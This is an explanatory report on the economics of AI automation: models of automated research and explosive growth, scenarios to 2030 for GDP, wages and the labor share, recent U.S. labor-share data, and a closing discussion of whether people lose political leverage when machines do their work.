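Restrepo also calculates what share of compute should go to science, which depends on the same two preferences as the Euler equation for saving, δ and η. With δ at 0.04 and η at 2, science should receive about 12 percent of compute in the long run. An economy that starts with less knowledge than its research resources can sustain should give science more at first.

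In Restrepo's model, growth does not explode, because compute grows at the same rate whatever scientists discover. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, higher output pays for more chips and research improves them, so the growth rate of compute can rise. Restrepo's result therefore describes what automated science would do if something outside the model, such as energy or chip factory capacity, held compute to a steady growth rate, but it does not show that such a limit exists.

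### What AI contributes to research now

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mid-1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design still better machines. Researchers have now begun using AI to speed up AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 report from CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, says that some observers see this as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see AI as another useful tool, like modern programming languages or the spreadsheet.

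Which view is right depends on how many of the tasks AI takes over. Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips without an explosion, because people continued to do most of the work. In the simplified condition with r_S at 1.1, AI that does half of software research multiplies the effect of any other improvement by 1/(1 − 0.55), or about 2.2. If AI does 80 percent, the multiplier is about 8. AI could therefore seem like just a good tool until quite late, with progress speeding up sharply as the last tasks are automated.

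Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a commentary on AI policy, reports that the main American AI labs have begun automating large fractions of their research and engineering. It predicts that their effective workforces will grow within a year or two from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them machines. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, expected in May that a model would train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least for models well behind the frontier. Clark thought frontier models might take longer because they cost far more and depend on the work of many highly skilled people.

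The number of AI workers is a poor measure of research effort, however. With hundreds of thousands of them, research effort would rise much less than the headcount if they had to wait for the same chips, or if people still had to choose the experiments and judge the results. A better sign of an explosion would be software efficiency that improves faster and faster while compute for experiments grows no faster than before.

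AI's role in other sciences is harder to express as a fraction of tasks. The best-known example of its use there is the protein-structure program that earned Demis Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Trammell and Korinek also cite evidence that firms investing in AI have grown mainly by developing new products. These examples show that AI can raise research output, but the feedback loop also requires the results to lead to more or better machines.

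### Labor's share if only research is automated

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone would probably leave labor's share of income above zero. Researchers would lose income, but they make up only one or two percent of the American workforce in Ekerdt and Wu's data. Other workers would still be needed to produce goods and services. If the new technology made those workers more productive and capital kept pace, wages would rise as fast as output, even if output exploded.

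Labor's share would also change little in Davidson and colleagues' Cobb–Douglas economy if AI automated only a few production tasks. If it automated 5 percent of them, the share would fall from 60 to 57 percent and stay there however fast output grew, so workers would receive most of the gains from an AI-driven growth explosion.

That outcome lasts only as long as production requires human labor. Automated researchers could also work on robots, which would become more profitable as wages rose. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect automated research to bring forward both full automation and the fall in labor's share that comes with it.

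## What forecasts to 2030 and the data so far show

Most of the growth models above describe where an economy ends up, but not when. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek and colleagues, gives scenarios for the years to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. Anton Korinek's other work and that of his coauthor Charles Jones fall on different sides of the dispute over explosive growth. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. Anthropic sells the technology whose effects the paper estimates, though the authors say the views are their own.

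### Three scenarios

The model is a version of the task model with a task elasticity of 0.5 and two groups of workers. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) employ 62 percent of American workers, and all other occupations, such as construction and electrical work, employ the rest. In the model, AI can do or assist with tasks only in cognitive occupations.

The three scenarios describe AI's progress with five inputs: how many tasks it can affect, how much of the work in those tasks people do with it, how much cheaper it makes that work, how often it replaces the worker instead of helping, and how many new human tasks appear for each one automated. All three start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI can affect tasks that account for 14 percent of pay, and firms use it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks, so about 1.4 percent of all paid work involves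 AI.

The table gives the inputs and results at the start of 2030. The last column uses survey answers from American adults. Without AI, GDP grows 2 percent a year in the model, the labor share is 60 percent and unemployment is 3.8 percent.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Survey median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% | 44% |
| Work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
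| Fall in the cost of that work | 26% | 36% | 55% | 36% |
| AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% | 47% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 (assumed) |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +8.6% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% | 57.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% | +2.6% |
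| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% | +0.6% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% | +6.4% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% | 4.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

Most of the productivity gain in the substantial scenario can be calculated by multiplying three numbers. Labor receives 60 percent of income, AI is involved in 12 percent of paid work (0.30 × 0.40), and it cuts the cost of that work by 36 percent, or 0.45 in logarithms. Total factor productivity therefore rises by about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or 3 percent. GDP rises by more because the return on capital goes up, owners invest more, and the capital stock ends up 14 percent larger than it would have been.

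The change in labor's share depends on how much work AI takes over and how much of that new tasks restore. When a machine takes over a task, everything firms paid people to do it goes to capital, even if the machine is barely cheaper. In the substantial scenario, AI takes over 9 percent of human work and new tasks restore a quarter of that, so labor's share falls by nearly 7 percent, or about four percentage points.

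In the extreme scenario, labor's share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital receive nearly all the gain. Electricians and nursing assistants earn much more because their work is scarce and complements cognitive work, which has become cheap. Cognitive workers lose nearly as much in total pay as other workers gain.

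### What drives the results, and what is missing

The wage results depend heavily on how much more capital investors supply when its return rises. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors supply 3 percent more capital when its rental price rises 1 percent. If investors supplied only 1 percent more, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9 percent below its no-AI level instead of 10 percent above. If investors supplied any amount at an unchanged return, the average wage would be 30 percent above that level, in line with Caselli and Manning's result.

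Unemployment depends on how fast cognitive wages adjust. In the baseline, they close half of the gap to the market-clearing wage each year. With fully flexible wages, the extreme scenario has almost no extra unemployment, but cognitive wages fall by 42 percent. With very sticky wages, cognitive wages end up 3 percent above their no-AI level, but 24 percent of cognitive workers have no job. Economists don't agree on how sticky wages are, so the 17.9 percent in the table is much less certain than the prediction that cognitive workers will lose either wages or jobs.

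Korinek and colleagues list many things the model omits, including catastrophic risks, politics, business cycles and financial crises. In the model, workers who lose their jobs do not cut their spending in a way that causes further job losses. Everyone in a group earns the same wage, so the model cannot represent a displaced manager who takes a junior post.

Two other omissions matter more for the dispute about growth. The model assumes no advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. It also includes little feedback from research: AI raises research budgets only by raising GDP, and better ideas do not automate further tasks. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would otherwise have been. The model therefore cannot produce the explosive growth in Davidson and colleagues' work, in which Korinek also took part. The authors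 say their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is likely a lower bound.

Third, the model omits any improvement in machines at the tasks they already did before 2024. Jones and Tonetti credit such improvement with keeping labor's share up, so the scenarios may overstate how far the share would fall for a given amount of automation.

### What Americans expect

In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults about AI's future, and their answers varied widely. About a quarter said AI could already build and maintain a working software product as well as a skilled professional. While 39 percent expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, 40 percent said it never would. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time on a task suited to it, and 49 percent thought it would cut the time by at least half.

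Korinek and colleagues converted each person's survey answers into inputs and ran the model on them. The median results are close to the substantial scenario, partly because the researchers used that scenario's values for new tasks, the supply of capital and the stickiness of wages, which the survey did not ask about. Only 3,259 people answered every question needed for the calculation. The survey is useful for showing what the public believes, but it adds no evidence about what AI will do.

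### Why published estimates differ so much

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the best-known low estimate, uses nearly the same formula. It estimates that about 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, that firms will find it profitable to use AI on about 23 percent of those within ten years (4.6 percent of all tasks), and that total costs on the tasks where they use it will fall by about 14 percent. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the decade. The modest scenario reaches a similar gain by 2030.

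In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but chose different values for each factor from the available studies. Their median estimate was about 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's. Comparing AI with the spread of electricity and information technology produced a range of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. Since the theory is the same, the tenfold gap comes from judgments about how many tasks AI can do, how quickly firms adopt it and how much it saves them. Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on early experiments with chatbots, which provide little evidence about AI agents that finish a day's work alone.

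Epoch AI's GATE model, which Ege Erdil and colleagues published in 2025, simulates a loop in which investors buy compute, compute and better algorithms let AI do a larger fraction of tasks, and the extra output pays for more compute. Tasks are complements, so bottlenecks slow the loop for a while, but the model assumes that enough compute can eventually automate every task. Given that assumption, very fast growth follows, much as in the AK economy, and GATE ties the timing of that growth to investment. Korinek and colleagues use GATE as one of the benchmarks for their extreme scenario.

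These estimates are for different scenarios. Acemoglu estimates how much a particular set of AI tools would add to economic output if little else changed, while GATE models what happens if the tools keep improving until no tasks are left for people to do.

### Labor's share in the official data

In the United States, labor's share of output in nonfarm business was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and still 63.9 percent in early 2000, a figure that Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) cites. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released August 6, put the share at 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau lowered this to 52.8 percent in September. It then reported 53.0 percent for the third quarter, which The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) also describes as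 the lowest on record. The third-quarter figure can be a record low only if the Bureau has since revised the second-quarter figure upward.

The labor share for the first quarter of 2026 was 54.1 percent when Hiring Lab (2026) reported it and 53.7 percent a few months later. Revisions of this size are normal, so quarterly changes of a few tenths of a point mean very little.

Other measures put labor's share at quite different levels. The scenarios start from 60 percent, but Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up less than half of gross domestic income. It adds that 2026 could become the only year since 1929 with a share below half.

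Measures of labor's share differ in what they count as labor income and in what they divide it by. In an economy with $100 of income, employees might earn $50, the self-employed $10, and sales and property taxes might take $7, leaving $33 for profit, rent and depreciation. Employees' pay is 50 percent of the total. But if two thirds of self-employment income is counted as pay for work, and the taxes are left out because they go to neither workers nor owners, labor's share is 56.7/93, or 61 percent.

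The Bureau's series covers about three quarters of the economy, excluding government, nonprofit institutions and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. The Bureau also assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. Comparing changes within one series is safer than comparing levels across several.

Tax law also distorts the trend in labor's share. Many American firms have changed their legal form so that their owners' earnings count as business profit instead of salary. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, by econjared, describes work in which Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the fall to this reclassification. Most of the reclassified pay is in professional services, finance and health care, where the owner and the worker are often the same person.

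### How much of the fall could be due to AI

Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes the record low in labor's share at least partly to AI adoption. The speed of the recent decline makes this explanation appealing. Labor's share fell more than two points in a year and a half, from 55.3 percent in early 2025, which is faster than in the substantial scenario.

Most of the decline in labor's share came too early for AI to explain it. The share has fallen by roughly 11 points since 2000, and between eight and nine of those points were lost by early 2025. Late that year, only 18 percent of American firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau survey that Korinek and colleagues cite.

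Their model also gives a rough upper limit on how much AI can have lowered the labor share since then. Given the mid-2026 estimates of AI use, it implies a fall of about 0.2 points under the modest scenario's assumptions about automation and new tasks, and about 0.8 points under the extreme scenario's, which is a third of the actual fall since early 2025. AI's contribution could be somewhat larger, because the estimate of AI use is conservative and the calculation leaves out profits from selling chips and data centers.

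Inflation explains the recent drop better. Labor's share falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than prices and productivity together, as econjared points out. The Bureau's August figures for the business sector show which of the three changed:

| Change over the year | To the second quarter of 2025 | To the second quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly pay and benefits | +4.3% | +3.6% |
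| Prices of what businesses produce | +2.0% | +4.7% |
| Output per hour | +2.1% | +2.1% |
| Labor share (pay minus prices minus productivity) | +0.2% | −3.2% |

Productivity grew equally fast in both years. Almost four fifths of the swing came from prices and the rest from slower pay growth. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that oil had driven much of the inflation. He also wrote that the productivity gains behind the longer divergence largely predate the AI boom. If prices are the cause, labor's share should partly recover once pay catches up with them. It had not recovered by the third quarter, when productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent and hourly pay at 2.9 percent.

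Economists have proposed several other causes for the long decline in labor's share since 2000, and the timing fits some better than others. Declining union membership fits worst on its own, because membership fell for decades before 2000 while labor's share drifted down by only a couple of points. But Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) describes a marked loss of bargaining power since the pandemic, so weak unions may have mattered more once other pressures arrived.

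Globalization fits the timing of the fall in labor's share well, since China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013) that the share fell most in industries that faced the largest increase in imports. But trade cannot easily explain why labor's share has kept falling in services.

Market power is another well-supported explanation for the fall in labor's share. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), by Autor and four co-authors, shows that the typical firm's labor share barely fell, while sales shifted to very large firms that had always paid workers a smaller share of revenue. High profits also support this explanation. Michael Feroli of JPMorgan finds that the return on capital in nonfinancial corporations rose distinctly at the time of the pandemic and has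 been unusually high since. The increase came before generative AI could have affected it, though the largest firms may also be the ones that automate most.

The remaining possible explanation is automation that predates AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2019 that the creation of new tasks roughly kept pace with automation between 1947 and 1987, but ran at only about half the rate of automation over the next thirty years. This would lower labor's share gradually, so it can't fully explain the sudden drop after 2000. Every rich country can buy the same technology, so automation should also have lowered the share in all of them, but the share rose slightly in the Japanese and European data that Autor and Kausik used. The American decline probably has several causes, with AI so far among the smaller ones.

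### Nordhaus's tests

Labor's share of income is one of several indicators that should change before growth takes off. William Nordhaus compiled a set of them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his framework, growth can accelerate in two ways. Consumers might spend a rising share of their money on goods that computing makes cheap, so that the fastest-improving industries come to dominate the economy. Or firms might replace labor with information technology so easily that capital alone drives growth.

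Each route should produce early signs in the data. On the first, the share of spending on information goods should rise as their prices fall. On the second, productivity growth should speed up, capital should grow faster than output, capital's share of income should rise, and information technology should make up a growing share of the capital stock. Nordhaus found most of these signs missing. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that any acceleration would be many decades away.

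The 2026 figures do not resolve the most important test. Output per hour in nonfarm business has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, well above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.1 percent average since 1947. The strong third quarter is weak evidence by itself, because growth over the full year was again 2.1 percent. Mutikani's Reuters report, *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, still describes large gains from AI as something economists hope for.

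Capital's share of income has been rising faster than it was when Nordhaus wrote, partly because of inflation and tax law. Among his tests, the result for information capital has changed the most, since Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute is now growing many times faster than the economy. Productivity growth has not yet sped up.

A negative result on these tests is only mildly reassuring, because the tests extrapolate trends and in several of the models growth speeds up late and abruptly.

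### What has happened to workers who use AI

Economy-wide averages could hide large effects on particular groups, so economists have also looked at payroll and employment records. The most alarming result comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to that of workers the same age in the least exposed occupations. Older workers in the most exposed occupations saw no such decline. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace work rather than assist with it, and pay hardly changed.

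The obvious alternative explanation is that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies stopped hiring. To account for this, the study compares workers within the same firm, and the pattern remains when technology firms are excluded. AI is therefore a plausible cause, though firms that hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic might also have cut back on those jobs.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI with official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent on earnings or hours. Workers reported saving around 3 percent of their time. The data end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

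A third study, by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, falls in between. It measures exposure by what people actually use the company's model for at work. In early 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory reported no systematic rise in unemployment among American workers in the most exposed occupations, but some signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into them.

The three findings can be reconciled. In the labor market that Korinek and colleagues describe, about 7 percent of cognitive workers quit each year even in normal times, so an employer can shrink by that much without dismissing anyone if it doesn't replace them. People looking for their first job would notice this well before it affected the pay or hours of those who already have one. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by only about 4 percent in three and a half years, so the early signs should be slow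 hiring and few layoffs. An ordinary hiring slump looks the same, however, and job openings across the economy rose in September 2026 while layoffs stayed about the same.

### Whether the data can tell the positions apart

Korinek and colleagues conclude that nothing observed so far rules out any of their three scenarios. The scenarios are designed to start from the same point, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, use and resulting productivity gains are growing.

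The modest scenario will be hard to confirm even then, because it adds 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, while the growth of output per hour ranged from an annual rate of about −1 percent to more than 5 percent within 2025 alone. The other two scenarios would be easy to detect. The American economy grew by 4.7 percent in the best year of the dot-com boom, so several years above 5 percent would be strong evidence against the slow path that Jones and Tonetti project by extending past patterns. Such growth would still be compatible with their other simulation, in which all machines improve as fast as computers.

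Relative wages are a better test of whether AI is causing labor's share to fall. If the cause were big firms gaining market power, workers of all kinds should lose, while import competition would mostly hurt manufacturing workers. In the scenarios, AI raises the pay of electricians and carers relative to that of managers and programmers, by 6 percent in the substantial scenario and about 50 percent in the extreme one. A shift of that kind, together with a high return on capital and heavy investment, would be hard to explain without AI.

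The long-run positions differ over tasks that AI has barely reached. The full-automation case and Restrepo's ceiling on wages both apply only once machines can do physical work too, and Jones and Tonetti's weak links could hold growth back even after AI has taken over half of all office work. If the economy followed the extreme scenario to 2030, that would settle the argument about cognitive work, but the long-run disagreements could continue until it was clear whether robots would become cheap enough to take over physical work.

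## The argument that people lose political power when their work is not needed

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and owners need people to run their businesses. Some economists, political scientists and AI researchers argue that ordinary people have political rights largely because of this dependence. On this view, the ability to withhold their work gave people the leverage to win the vote, public schools and welfare programs, and full automation would take that leverage away.

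The growth models support the claim that full automation would end the dependence on people's work. Whether that dependence won people their rights is a harder, historical question. States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common for only about 200. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracy spread and finds that elites shared power mostly when it served their interests. They needed soldiers and educated workers, and they had less to fear from voters once incomes became more equal.

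### Who would lose power, and to whom

The political scientist Carles Boix argues that democracy lasts only while election losers would rather accept the result than overturn it. He argues in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021) that rich people accept democracy more readily when incomes are fairly equal, when they are so rich that higher taxes hardly hurt them, and when they can move their assets abroad. Boix considers "quasi-automation", in which AI replaces everyone except highly skilled workers, more likely than full automation. Either would widen the gap between owners and most workers.

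Boix still thinks rich democracies would probably survive, because politicians who ignored the losers from automation would lose elections. Of 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, none happened in a country with an income per person above $10,000. Boix is more worried about poorer countries, which could lose their factories once cheap labor is no longer a reason to locate there.

The record of rich democracies is less reassuring than it looks, because they all needed their workers. The Gulf monarchies became rich without needing most of their citizens' work, but they were never democracies, so they do not count as democratic breakdowns. Boix also expected AI to make wealth more mobile, but *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that AI's computing needs have increased investment in fixed assets and given technology companies a stronger interest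 in capturing their regulators. By Boix's reasoning, owners who cannot move their data centers have more to fear from voters.

In *AI's Economic Peril*, Bell and Korinek (2023) describe a feedback loop in which inequality weakens democracy and a weaker democracy does less to reduce inequality. In their summary for the Brookings Institution, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), they write that a sudden displacement of workers could speed up the loop and leave society stuck with much greater inequality and less of a voice for ordinary citizens.

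*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on what states and companies gain by investing in people. A state that lives on income taxes benefits from good schools, and a company that needs engineers has to treat them well. If AI does the work, the state and the company lose these reasons to invest in people. Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or minerals neglect their citizens. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to replace increasingly senior staff.

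In these accounts, power passes to a small group of people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think that even this group could lose control. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. Competition would push firms and governments to hand decisions to AI, because those that refused would fall behind. People might stay rich while losing influence, or eventually be unable to afford land and energy.

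### What withholding labor would cost

The growth models offer a way to measure economic leverage. In the following illustrative calculation, which does not come from any of these authors, everyone in the CES economy stops working after capital has risen tenfold while labor stayed at one unit. The table also shows the result when capital reaches 1,000.

| ε | Labor share, capital 10 | Output lost, capital 10 | Labor share, capital 1,000 | Output lost, capital 1,000 |
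| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 94% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 32% | 54% | 4.5% | 9% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 13% | 13% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

When ε is one or less, nothing can be produced without labor, however many machines there are. When ε is above one, machines can produce something by themselves, and the fraction of output lost without labor is 1 − (1 − labor share)^(1/ρ). This fraction shrinks toward zero as capital accumulates.

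Owners lose less than the figures in the table, because they do not pay wages during a strike. If ε is 2, a complete strike reduces their income by 32 percent when capital is 10 and by 4.5 percent when it is 1,000. If machines and people are perfect substitutes, owners lose nothing, because the wages saved equal the output lost.

Labor's share of income does not show whether labor is essential. It is 13 percent in each of these three economies:

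| Economy | Output lost if half of workers stop | If nine in ten stop | If everyone stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect substitutes, capital of 10 | 6.5% | 12% | 13% |
| ε = 2, capital of 100 | 7.5% | 17% | 24% |
| ε = 0.5, capital of 1, each worker ten times as productive | 11.5% | 54% | 100% |

In the last economy, labor's share is low because labor is plentiful relative to machines, but production still stops without workers. The share does indicate how much a small strike would reduce output. If one worker in a hundred stopped working, output would fall by about 0.13 percent in all three economies. Being essential therefore gives workers much more power only if nearly all of them can stop at once, which takes organization and enough savings to live on. A sudden strike would reduce output more at first than these figures imply, because firms need time to reorganize production around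 their machines.

People can have jobs but little leverage. In Restrepo's model, everyone may still work for a good wage, yet output would hardly fall if they all stopped. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations with permanent weak links, by contrast, people do only 3 percent of tasks, but nothing gets produced without them.

### When only a few people are essential

Automation might leave a small group of specialists whom machines cannot replace, such as engineers who maintain the power grid. Suppose they make up 1 percent of the population, receive 5 percent of output, and could stop all production. A government could double their pay for another 5 percent of output. That would cost far less than making concessions to everyone. The other 99 percent would have no economic leverage of their own.

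Specialists might use their position on behalf of others. In Iran in late 1978, a strike by a few tens of thousands of oil workers cut off much of the government's revenue and helped bring down the Shah. But under Boix's quasi-automation, highly skilled workers gain from AI along with the owners, so they would have less reason to side with everyone else. Rulers could also train replacements or pay for research to automate the remaining tasks.

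People would keep broader leverage if the essential work were something almost anyone could do, such as basic care. No individual could demand much, because employers could always hire someone else, but a large enough group could. Political power therefore depends on how many people can do the last tasks that need humans, as well as on whether such tasks exist.

### Why elites gave up power

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) presents the best-known economic theory of how people won the vote, which depends on the threat of revolution, not on strikes. In the model, a rich elite sets taxes, and the poor majority can organize a revolt only in some years. The elite can respond by paying transfers while the threat lasts or by extending the vote, which lets the poor set taxes from then on.

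Suppose 80 percent of people are poor and earn 50 each, while the rich earn 300, so average income is 100. The highest workable tax rate is 40 percent, because above that people would hide their production. The government shares the revenue equally, which leaves a poor person with 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100, or 70. A revolution destroys half of the economy, and the poor divide the rest, so each gets 62.5 a year. People value next year's income at 95 percent of this year's. Seen from a year in which revolt is possible, each outcome is worth as much to a poor person as this steady annual income:

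| Outcome | Equivalent annual income |
| --- | --- |
| No concessions | 50 |
| Transfers only when revolt is possible, one year in five | 54.8 |
| Revolution | 62.5 |
| Transfers only when revolt is possible, four years in five | 66.2 |
| The vote | 70 |

If revolt is possible only one year in five, the poor know that transfers will usually stop, so transfers alone cannot prevent a revolution. The elite has to offer something that lasts, though it might delay doing so, because the poor would accept transfers now if they expected to get the vote the next time they threatened revolt. If revolt is possible four years in five, the elite will have to keep paying, so transfers are enough. In this example, they stop being enough when revolt is possible in fewer than about 60 percent of years.

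Acemoglu and Robinson's model therefore implies, surprisingly, that a permanently strong labor movement may win welfare instead of the vote. They think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, created a welfare state in the 19th century without full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

Automation would change this calculation in two opposing ways. If poor people's income fell to 10 while the average stayed at 100, they would prefer a revolution as long as it destroyed less than 90 percent of the economy. Mass unemployment could make revolt more likely. But if machines could put down any revolt, the threat would disappear and the elite would have no reason to concede anything. In this theory, poor people's political power depends more on whether police and armies are automated than on whether offices and factories are.

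Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that the elite cannot take the vote back. They acknowledge that coups happen but argue that it is hard to exclude people once they have voted and formed parties. Yet in their own history of France, universal male suffrage arrived in 1849, new restrictions removed 2.8 million men from the rolls in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power in 1851. If rulers could easily take the vote back, it would be worth little more than a temporary transfer.

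### Evidence on revolts and reform

British politicians said they feared revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister whose electoral reform became law in 1832, said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The 1832 act followed two decades of riots, and later reforms followed new unrest. But the act left only 813,000 voters in a country of about 24 million. The 1867 act, passed a year after the Hyde Park riots, increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent by 1927.

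Statistical studies find a similar pattern. The threat of revolution is hard to measure, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutionary events in nearby countries as a proxy, since these could inspire rebels and frighten rulers. In Europe between 1820 and 1938, one additional event was associated with an increase of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote and with 75 percent higher odds of a major reform. For a country with a 3 percent chance of reform in a given year, 75 percent higher odds would mean a chance of about 5 percent.

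Revolutions abroad might coincide with other causes of reform. Aidt and Jensen control for income, urbanization, education, war and other factors. They calculate that unmeasured differences would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain the result. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* also reports a link between the threat of revolution and democratization in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007.

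Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not especially democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat, since crowds can frighten a government without many guns. The 1832 reform gives a better reason for doubt. Aidt and Franck find that violence influenced the 1831 election, but that members of Parliament voting on the bill responded to petitions, meetings and demonstrations. Peaceful protest may have worked because it showed how many people could turn to violence, or because politicians wanted to satisfy public opinion.

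Women's suffrage fits the theory less well. In his worldwide study *Conquered or Granted?*, Adam Przeworski concludes that poorer men won the vote by threatening revolution, while women mostly got it because parties hoped to win their support. Competition for votes can therefore extend rights to people whom rulers do not fear, but only where elections already matter.

The theory also implies that cheaper repression makes reform less likely. In Aidt and Jensen's version, elites extend the vote only if putting down a revolt would cost them more than everything they expect to lose under democracy. In the numerical example, democracy reduces a rich person's income from 300 to 220 a year. At the same discount rate, that loss is worth 1,600 today, so each rich person would pay up to about five years' income to avoid it.

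Boix expects AI to help governments more through surveillance than through weapons, because surveillance lets them find opponents early and target only those people. China's surveillance network already had 176 million cameras in 2017. Digital technology can also help protesters organize, but Boix reports little evidence that it has helped them democratize authoritarian states.

### Soldiers and voters

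Governments may also have extended the vote because they needed soldiers. They could force men to fight, but men with political rights had more reason to accept the duty. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, using global data since the Napoleonic Wars. Their sample was the 1,371 country-years in which some men could not vote. Governments extended male suffrage to poorer groups in 47 of them, or about 3 percent.

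Conscription made an extension of the vote more likely, but only during wars. It had no effect on women's suffrage or on other democratic reforms, such as making governments answer to elected parliaments. This suggests that conscripts received the vote in return for their service. If rulers had feared armed men coming home, one would expect broader reforms just after wars ended. The study covers only 47 extensions, so it is better evidence that a bargain existed than of how much it contributed to democracy.

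The size of armies has changed with technology before. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), which covers 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, finds that railroads made mass armies possible in the 19th century. In the late 20th century, precise long-range weapons made them less desirable. Many rich democracies have since ended conscription without taking away anyone's vote.

Rights can therefore outlast the military need that helped people win them. But these countries still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, and their smaller armies still consisted of people. Kulveit and colleagues emphasize that soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, especially orders to attack the communities they come from. A fully automated force would remove that restraint as well, and no modern democracy has been through such a change.

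### Governments that live on oil

Oil states are the closest existing example of governments that do not depend on taxing their citizens' work. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. The pattern also held outside the Middle East and for other minerals. Ross found some support for several explanations: oil governments can keep taxes low and spend generously, they can afford larger security forces, and oil wealth does not move people into jobs that help them organize. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross estimated that oil states were about 50 percent more likely than others to have autocratic rulers.

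These comparisons may attribute to oil the effects of other differences between countries. Saudi Arabia might have been a monarchy even without oil, for example. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and that in many of the tests countries became more democratic.

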